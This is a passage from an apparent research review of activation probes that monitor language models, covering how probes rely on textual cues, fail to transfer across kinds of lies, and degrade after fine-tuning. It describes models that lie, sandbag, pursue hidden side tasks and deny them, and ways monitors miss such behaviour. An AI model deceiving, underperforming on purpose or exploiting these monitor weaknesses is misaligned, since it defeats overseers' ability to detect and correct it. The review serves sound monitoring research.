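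Authorship is a cue that a person could easily miss in the data. Developers often write examples of rare behaviours themselves or have another model write them. These examples are called off-policy, and examples the monitored model produced itself are called on-policy. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, the spam task was off-policy because its emails came from an existing collection, and the honesty task was on-policy.

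If the bad examples come from another model and the good ones from the monitored model, a probe can separate them by author. The activations may well contain the information needed to do this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to text they generated themselves, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted. When the probe is in use, the monitored model writes both good and bad responses, so the cue disappears.

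Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, compared four ways of producing training examples and found that the choice mattered far more for some behaviours than for others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, summarises the result as mattering most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response, and less for those defined by its surface form. Kirch and colleagues also looked for a way to predict probe failure when no natural on-policy examples exist. They found that probes that worked on responses the model gave under an incentive to misbehave also tended to work on natural ones.

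### When the text no longer gives the behaviour away

A probe may also depend on text that openly reveals the behaviour, such as an instruction to underperform. When Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) removed such text in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, AUC fell by 10 to 30 points, depending on the setting. A 30-point fall would take a probe from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. If the test inputs include such text, an operator therefore learns little about how well the probe would detect a model that misbehaves without mentioning it.

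In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models judge who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, after the user had hinted at a preferred answer. A monitor then had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Each monitor was a small trainable addition to the model's weights, more flexible than a linear probe, that switched on after the conversation and answered a yes-or-no question about it. They trained and tested separate monitors on the original conversation and on altered versions of it, always using the model's behaviour in the original conversation as the label.

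| Conversation behind the activations | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, packed into one user message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Light paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The monitors lost about 0.01 AUC without the exact computations that produced the answer, and 0.07 to 0.10 without the exact wording. Running the same text through the same model again would therefore recover most of the information they used. However, the loss from paraphrasing may also come from labels that no longer fit the text, because rewording a question can change how the model would have answered without the hint.

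Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, which left no trace in the text. The same kind of monitor also learned to distinguish these two cases. Monitors can therefore detect more than surface cues when the training data contains no such cues.

### Where a cue is good enough

For some behaviours, relying on the text does little harm. Whether a message is spam or concerns a medical emergency depends on its content, and the words that indicate this will usually appear in deployment too. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on synthetic messages, and the probes then ranked real medical notes and conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did.

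That result required careful preparation of the data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied heavily on a few telltale words. The researchers therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages about each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a classifier based on word counts to discard messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance further.

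How varied a probe's training data needs to be depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B for three properties, using several kinds of synthetic conversation for each, and measured how well a probe trained on only one kind performed on the others.

| | High-stakes situation | Reply harmful to a person | Reply follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of examples for half the possible gain | 22 | 22 | 164 |
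| AUC on the other kinds, synthetic data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC on the other kinds, real data | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or embellishing. A probe that learns to detect one of these failures learns little about the others. Instruction probes trained on synthetic data from a general description of the task reached an average AUC of only 0.71, even with 590 examples. Probes trained on data from the test distributions reached 0.98, so the activations contained the information, but the synthetic examples had failed to cover it.

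Another remedy is to ask the model to classify the message, since models can often recognise harm when asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) does this by rewording the temporary added text from David and colleagues' remedy for typos as a classification instruction. Compared with no added text, the instruction raised the average AUC on datasets left out of training by almost 4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 3 on Gemma-4-12B, but by less than 1 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", with no mention of malice, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

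These remedies help much less when the same words can come from either behaviour. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model doesn't know the right one or is underperforming on purpose. Varied examples don't solve this, because the developer can't label them without knowing the model's intent.

Developers often get around the labelling problem by telling the model what to do. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes pairs in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. The topic, wording and author of the response are identical, but the instruction is now a cue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied". With equal numbers of both instructions, the rate is

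½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the share of cases in which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies in 10% of cases under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the label is right 75% of the time. If it always obeys, the rate is 100%, and the data cannot distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Some probes do seem to manage without explicit statements of intent: *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probes caught deception the models did not put into words.

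Even where harm is visible in the text, a cue is no longer enough to detect it once users have a reason to avoid that cue. For example, an attacker who learns that the monitor flags instructions can ask a question instead.

### Controls

A text-only baseline, such as the word-based classifier that nearly matched the probes for flattery, is the easiest way to check whether cues could explain a result. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used four versions, based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. The character version was the strongest, so beating only a single-word baseline is fairly weak evidence that a probe detects more than cues.

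Some baselines score so high that a probe can hardly beat them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that word counts separated a standard test set for evaluation awareness with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Noël also built directions from the same prompts as a published study, but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the test, so that the directions were meaningless. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the score came from whichever layer separated the test set best, which gave each direction many chances to score well by luck.

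A text baseline that scores well below the probe is evidence in the probe's favour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for detecting sentiment from activations, against 0.83 for a baseline that uses words and word pairs and handles phrases like "not bad" poorly. The comparison is fair only if the baseline has all the text the model had processed when the probe read its activations, which Gao requires of any valid test. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes were only modestly better than a text baseline before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. But the baseline used only the prompt, so the probes' extra information might have been readable in the written reasoning.

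Matched pairs test whether a probe relies on a particular cue by holding that cue fixed while the behaviour changes. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that relies only on topic scores 0.5. The reverse test keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the cue, as Devbunova did with layout. Matched pairs can rule out only the cues that their designer thought of.

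Testing a probe on held-out domains, such as the datasets Fomin left out, can expose cues that nobody anticipated. Fomin warns that the result will be too optimistic if the datasets were constructed the same way. An average across datasets can also hide total failures. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent and 43% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was left out. On Qwen-3.5-2B, a probe built the same way detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, so developers need to repeat the test for each model.

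## Do lie and deception detectors carry over to new kinds of deception?

Deception is harder to label than spam or cyberattacks because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a stricter notion, strategic deception, in which the model must also be trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Clear natural examples of deception are rare, so researchers mostly train and test detectors on lies they have instructed, pressured or trained a model to tell. A monitor built this way is useful only if it also works on other kinds of lies.

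### Strong results on Llama-3.3-70B

An early test gave encouraging results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple datasets. One consisted of the pairs described earlier, which differ only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. The other contained responses to roleplaying scenarios.

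Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on a confidential tip, and its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. A threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

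In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, training on the instruction pairs leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe learns the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement is true. For example, the probe receives activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false.

The false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it may be much higher for honest replies in fictional or tense situations. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained with the same default instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

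The threshold was also a problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the method at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not match the published description. A response's score is the average over its tokens, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate should be the 99th percentile of the harmless responses' averages. The code took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores pooled across those responses, which gives long responses more influence than short ones. With the threshold set per response, the share of deceptive roleplaying responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUC.

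### New settings, styles and motives

Lie detectors seem to keep working when only the topic of the lie changes. In *Rift* (2026), probes on a small Qwen model were trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* notes that the probes may have learned to recognise that template.

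Changing the style can lower a probe's performance much more. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored it to an average of about 0.98, even on styles absent from that data.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies, varying both the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed near chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested new probes on four of these settings with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on standard benchmark data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of invented,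 omitted and exaggerated facts.

| What the model lies about | AUC, early layer | AUC, later layer | AUC of a probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, after training to hide it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

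The last column shows results from the later layer. These are an optimistic upper bound because the probes used labelled examples from the test setting and activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

An AUC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, because the probe ranked the honest reply as more deceptive in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUC to 0.87 in this setting but lower it to 0.16 for lies about identity. An operator would also need labelled examples of the new lies to know that the sign was wrong. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these two kinds of lie in opposite ways. The probe may instead be partly tracking tone. A model that denies dangerous knowledge sounds like a cautious, well-behaved assistant, so such a probe would rank the denial as honest.

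More complex probes did not solve the problem. The average AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.48 when the probe included interactions between pairs of features, or when it was limited to two dimensions meant to separate truth from negation.

Transfer also depends on whether the model was told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told when the scenario only gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.981 on other spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached only 0.918 on spontaneous ones. A classifier trained on instructed lies to also identify the type of lie did much worse, correctly labelling 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

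The directions that separate honest from deceptive responses were partly the same in the two settings. Their cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A probe that uses a partly shared direction can rank responses fairly well but still miss most deceptive ones when few false positives are allowed. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the harmful and harmless averages were 3 standard deviations apart. If the noise is equal in every direction and a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the best one, the averages of its scores are only 1.5 standard deviations apart. Its AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, but its recall at 1% false positives falls from 75% to 20%.

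The cosine similarity is the same both ways, so it cannot explain why transfer worked better in one direction. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects lies that leave more obvious ones. All of this evidence comes from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

Training a model to lie creates another difficulty. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. One assumed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

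Cooney and colleagues trained a new detector for each model. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses let through. Guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms. A new probe, which took its activations from the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the model organisms, so some of the lost accuracy came from thresholds that no longer suited the scores.

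Cooney and colleagues also tested whether this fall came from the extra training or from the kind of lie. They gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender as an instruction, with no extra training. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe still did no better than guessing, so it failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop in performance.

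Detectors more powerful than probes also struggled with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected on-policy lies in 12 settings. The models denied abilities, agreed with users' mistakes, gave false reasons for their answers and contradicted facts they had stated earlier. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to report whether they had lied, and tested them on the rest. These detectors are not activation probes, because the training added a small update to the model's own weights.

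The AUC on the types of deception used in training rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. The detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on one form of claimed inability involving ASCII characters helped detect deliberately weak chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help detect deception in roleplay.

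### Disputed labels

Some of these apparent failures may be labeling errors. Hopkins and colleagues first asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the cases labeled as flattery were probably random changes of answer.

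Smith and colleagues describe three reasons why a contradiction may not show strategic deception. The first is that the contradiction may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name.

Roleplay can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a common honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that all was well, in a reply that included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

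A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. With the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked. Gemini may therefore have been honestly stating a false belief when it claimed to be Qwen, even though it would answer differently without the prompt.

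Lie labels may be wrong even when a question has a single right answer. One Liars' Bench setting tests whether a model gives wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with 13% of them in samples labelled honest and 34% in samples labelled as lies, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

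Errors like these limit the score that any detector can reach. If a share a of the lie labels and a share b of the honest labels are wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUC of

1 − (a + b)/2.

If all the disputed labels in this setting were wrong, the limit on AUC would be 0.765. Moustafa and colleagues' best-case probes came close to that in the same setting, reaching 0.75 and 0.82, although the disputed labels came from a different model. Wrong labels could therefore explain much of the gap between these probes and a perfect score, but they cannot explain an AUC of 0.13 in a setting where another probe reached 0.95.

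Checking a model's beliefs more carefully creates its own bias. A researcher can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says only by detecting the hidden belief, so the test can include only lies that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues kept examples in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82 on the model organisms, higher than any probe, but Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to how they selected the examples.

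### Attempts to improve transfer

One approach is to limit what a probe can learn. The principal components of a set of activations are the directions along which they vary most. An activation can be written as the average activation plus a sum of components, Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is a direction and cᵢ is the amount of it. A probe that keeps only a chosen set K of components has the score

s = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ + b, with i in K,

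and cannot use a cue that lies entirely in the others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with three held-out deception datasets. With a small set of components, probes transferred almost as well as probes trained on the test data.

The set of components is hard to choose without labelled examples of the new lies. The researchers had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether they suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. For insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. For example, if the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.70 and the one trained on the test data had 0.95, this method would reach about 0.90 for insider trading and 0.76 for sandbagging.

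Another approach is to train a separate probe for each type of deception instead of one universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested instruction pairs aimed at 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, on ten datasets. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%.

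| How the probe was chosen | Mean AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates what an operator could achieve, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best probe. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance. On artificial test data for each type, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Cooney and colleagues tried this study's training data for a single probe across a wide range of models and found no gain, with median balanced accuracy going from 0.84 to 0.81.

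The most successful attempt, *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on much more data, up to 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. To avoid guessing what the model believes, it mostly used lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation. Typically, the assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't identify a lie from the first answer alone or the word "yes" alone.

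When testing the probes, the researchers often added such a question and scored both possible replies. For a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", where "no" would be the lie, the final score is

s("No") − s("Yes").

Subtracting one reply's score from the other's removes the effect of an unusual context that raises both scores by the same amount. This can help when the style or subject changes, but not when the context affects the two replies differently.

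These probes transferred to AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing their assigned work. On SHADE-Arena, one set of such tests, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model monitor that was given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

The recall figures are harder to apply to real use because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. In another set of tests, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because broader questions produced too many false alarms. An operator who did not know what to ask about might get worse results.

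The same probes also did well on most of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms. Their AUC was above 0.90 on four of the seven, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and only 0.63 on the one that underperformed at maths. But a simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie, had about the same median AUC across these seven and one other model organism. The probes' success on these model organisms therefore does not show that they detected information that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

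### Why does transfer fail?

The simplest explanation for poor transfer is that the training data are too narrow. If lies share an internal signal but the training examples also share a style, format or motive, a probe will learn a mixture of the two. If so, more varied data should improve results even on kinds of lie that the data do not include. Kumar's finding that performance recovered on unseen styles fits this well, as do the gains in *Telling FIBS* on agents that did not resemble the training data. The four probe designs in *Telling FIBS* performed similarly on most of the larger models, which suggests that the data mattered more than the design.

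Hopkins and colleagues, however, found that combining more lie types did not help on new ones, and most of the improvement they saw came within the first 400 training examples. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. But both studies combined far fewer sources than *Telling FIBS*, which also balanced its data to remove easy cues such as length, and Hopkins and colleagues' labels were much less certain. The two studies show that adding a few more kinds of lie is not enough, but they don't rule out that broad, carefully balanced data would help.

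Alternatively, models may represent several kinds of deception differently. If so, a probe should transfer well within a kind and poorly between kinds, and a set of probes each matched to one kind should beat a general probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the targeted probes' scores formed groups, with evasion, exaggeration and white lies in one and bluffing and concealment in another. Kumar found that a single direction gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with at least five dimensions recovered the signal. Luikham's cosines of about 0.5 also suggest that the representations of instructed and spontaneous lies partly overlap.

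Narrow training data could also explain these results, because probes that learned the cues of different datasets would also have different directions and form groups. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Testing one broadly trained detector on a kind of lie absent from its training data is more informative. *Telling FIBS* reports several successes on such tests, including on politically sensitive questions that some Chinese models answer falsely. Separate kinds of deception may therefore exist, but they seem to share enough for one flexible probe to detect many of them.

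The most pessimistic explanation is that some deception has no common internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An observer can recognise the pattern, but the program may find each such move by search, with no internal feature for that kind of attack. If deception were like this, a detector would miss some new forms of it even after very broad training.

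Hopkins and colleagues describe a case in which a lie detector might have nothing to detect. A model chooses an answer because a star marks it, then gives a plausible reason based on the question. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect, the model has no belief that contradicts its explanation. Two results in *Telling FIBS* are similar. The probe's AUC on the model that underperformed at maths rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Another model had learned to promote a fictional company only to business customers, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when talking to a free-tier user.

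For lies that contradict a clear belief, the success of broad training counts against this explanation, at least in current large models. It does not show whether a detector would work on a model that deceives strategically without writing down its reasoning. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test this, because researchers have no examples they can confidently label. Today's models usually need to reason in writing to carry out a complicated deception, so a monitor can also catch the clearest cases by reading the text.

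## Does a frozen monitor survive quantization and fine-tuning?

A monitor can also lose accuracy when engineers change the model's weights, even if users keep sending the same kinds of text. Two common changes are quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory, and fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further. In tests on small models, quantization usually left frozen linear probes almost as accurate as before, but fine-tuning often made them much less accurate.

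### Twelve updates to two models

Duan's benchmark is the broadest test, covering four monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first detects harmful prompts, and the second detects personal information such as names and addresses. The third, refusal-compliance, uses the XSTest dataset to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The fourth detects high-stakes situations in prompts generated from templates. Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, with 70% used for training. Duan trained five linear probes at each of six layers, using the last token of the prompt. Each probe used a different 85% of the training data.

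Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways, five of which were forms of quantization. INT8 stores each weight in 8 bits and NF4 in 4, GPTQ and AWQ round the weights more carefully, and W8A8 rounds the activations as well as the weights.

The other seven updates used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

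Duan's adapters had rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, training adjusts about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. One adapter trained the model to follow general instructions, another to refuse safely, and the third to remove personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter as a separate addition at run time and also merged permanently into W. The seventh update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. Duan used it only for the safety training.

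A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Duan planned 2,880 cells and completed 2,520, because the Gemma model had no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions. Before the full run, Duan set three criteria. A cell counted only if its original AUC was at least 0.75, a fall of 0.05 or more was a "big drop", and a final AUC below 0.70 was an "operational failure".

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
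|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had big drops. With any cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the share stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of LoRA fine-tuning.

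Separate and merged adapters compute the same function apart from rounding, so their near-identical results show that the damage came from the new weights and not from how the software served them.

The table is weaker evidence that QLoRA is worse than ordinary LoRA. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, so the difference may come from the training data. The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Duan's interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent, but the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight runs, four on each model. A ninth run with different data could easily fall outside that range.

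### Some monitors were much more fragile

The four monitors differed almost as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Original AUC | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Same, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 | −8.7 |
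| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 | −6.9 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 | −1.7 |

These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's cells involved only quantization, which caused just 16 of the 768 big drops. Even if all 16 were among the personal-information monitor's 360 big drops, the other 344 came from its 420 fine-tuning cells, so at least 82% of those cells had a big drop. The same calculation gives at least 50% for harmfulness, 28% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance.

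The personal-information monitor also started closest to the failure threshold, an AUC of 0.70. A drop of 0.15 was enough to take it below that threshold, compared with 0.29 for the refusal-compliance monitor. This partly explains why the personal-information monitor accounted for 179 of the 231 operational failures.

Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-information monitor is fragile. First, personal information is a narrow property that may occupy directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning could displace it more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. Second, one of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't fully explain the fragility, because the safety adapters retrained refusals and the refusal-compliance monitor hardly changed.

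The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at 1% false positives fell by almost 12 points. These recall figures are rough. Each test set had at most 300 prompts, about half of them harmless, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to one or two prompts.

### A second test disagrees about refusal

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar test on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes also separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. The table gives the average change in AUC over six layers.

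| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |

Fine-tuning again did more damage than quantization. However, quantization did cause some loss on the smaller model, most of it at a single layer. An operator who had chosen that layer would have had a worse monitor than the average suggests.

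The results conflict with Duan's on two other points. QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA, and the monitor that Duan found most stable lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC here, with the same dataset and, in one case, the same model. Differences in the fine-tuning data may explain the conflict, so a ranking of monitors by fragility may hold only for the updates used to produce it. More training examples did not reliably cause more damage, so an operator can't assume that a very small update is safe.

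Bakker and Louizos also tried probes whose inputs were the angles between an activation and the activations of fixed reference prompts. The version that combined all six layers lost at most 0.042.

### The signal moved more than it vanished

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning because the model no longer represents the property, or because it now represents it in a different direction. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, which would bring a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 back to about 0.948. This shows that the updated models still represented the property in a form that a linear probe could detect.

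Retraining alone can't show that the new probe uses the same feature as the old one. The new probe could have learned another cue that separates the two groups, as the probes that learned phrasing or layout did. Duan's repair experiments are stronger evidence that the signal moved, because a map fitted without labels made the original frozen probes work again.

Two further checks make it less likely that the drops resulted from quirks of the set-up. Safety adapters trained from three random seeds gave median changes in AUC within 0.024 of each other. In a small comparison of 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Monitors that check what a model writes may therefore degrade more than the main benchmark suggests.

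Movement of the activations that encode a property is called representation drift. Its simplest form is a rotation, which costs a frozen probe accuracy in the same way as the partly shared directions for instructed and spontaneous lies. Take the same example again, with harmful and harmless inputs 3 standard deviations apart and equal noise in every direction. If an update turns the direction that separates them by an angle θ while the probe stays fixed, the separation along the probe shrinks to 3 cos θ, so

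AUC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

recall at 1% false positives = Φ(3 cos θ − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Angle θ | Separation along the frozen probe | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 15° | 2.90 | 0.980 | 72% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.933 | 42% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 75° | 0.78 | 0.709 | 6% |

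The recall figures already assume the operator has reset the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. A new probe along the new direction would restore recall to 75%.

In this example, a rotation of 45° lowers AUC by 0.05, Duan's cutoff for a big drop, and cuts recall from 75% to 42%. The example also roughly reproduces the result for the high-stakes monitor, which happened to start at the same AUC of 0.983. A 0.014 drop in AUC corresponds to a rotation of about 28° and a loss of 13 points of recall, close to the 11.7 points that Duan measured.

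Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the update leaves the probe partly aligned with a direction in which harmless inputs vary a lot, such as one that encodes topic, the score also becomes noisier and accuracy falls faster than in the table.

Some fine-tuning causes only small rotations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes 30 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to play a different persona. Probes retrained on each version to detect whether a statement is true had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original probe, or an angle of about 14°. In the example above, a rotation of that size would lower recall by about 3 points.

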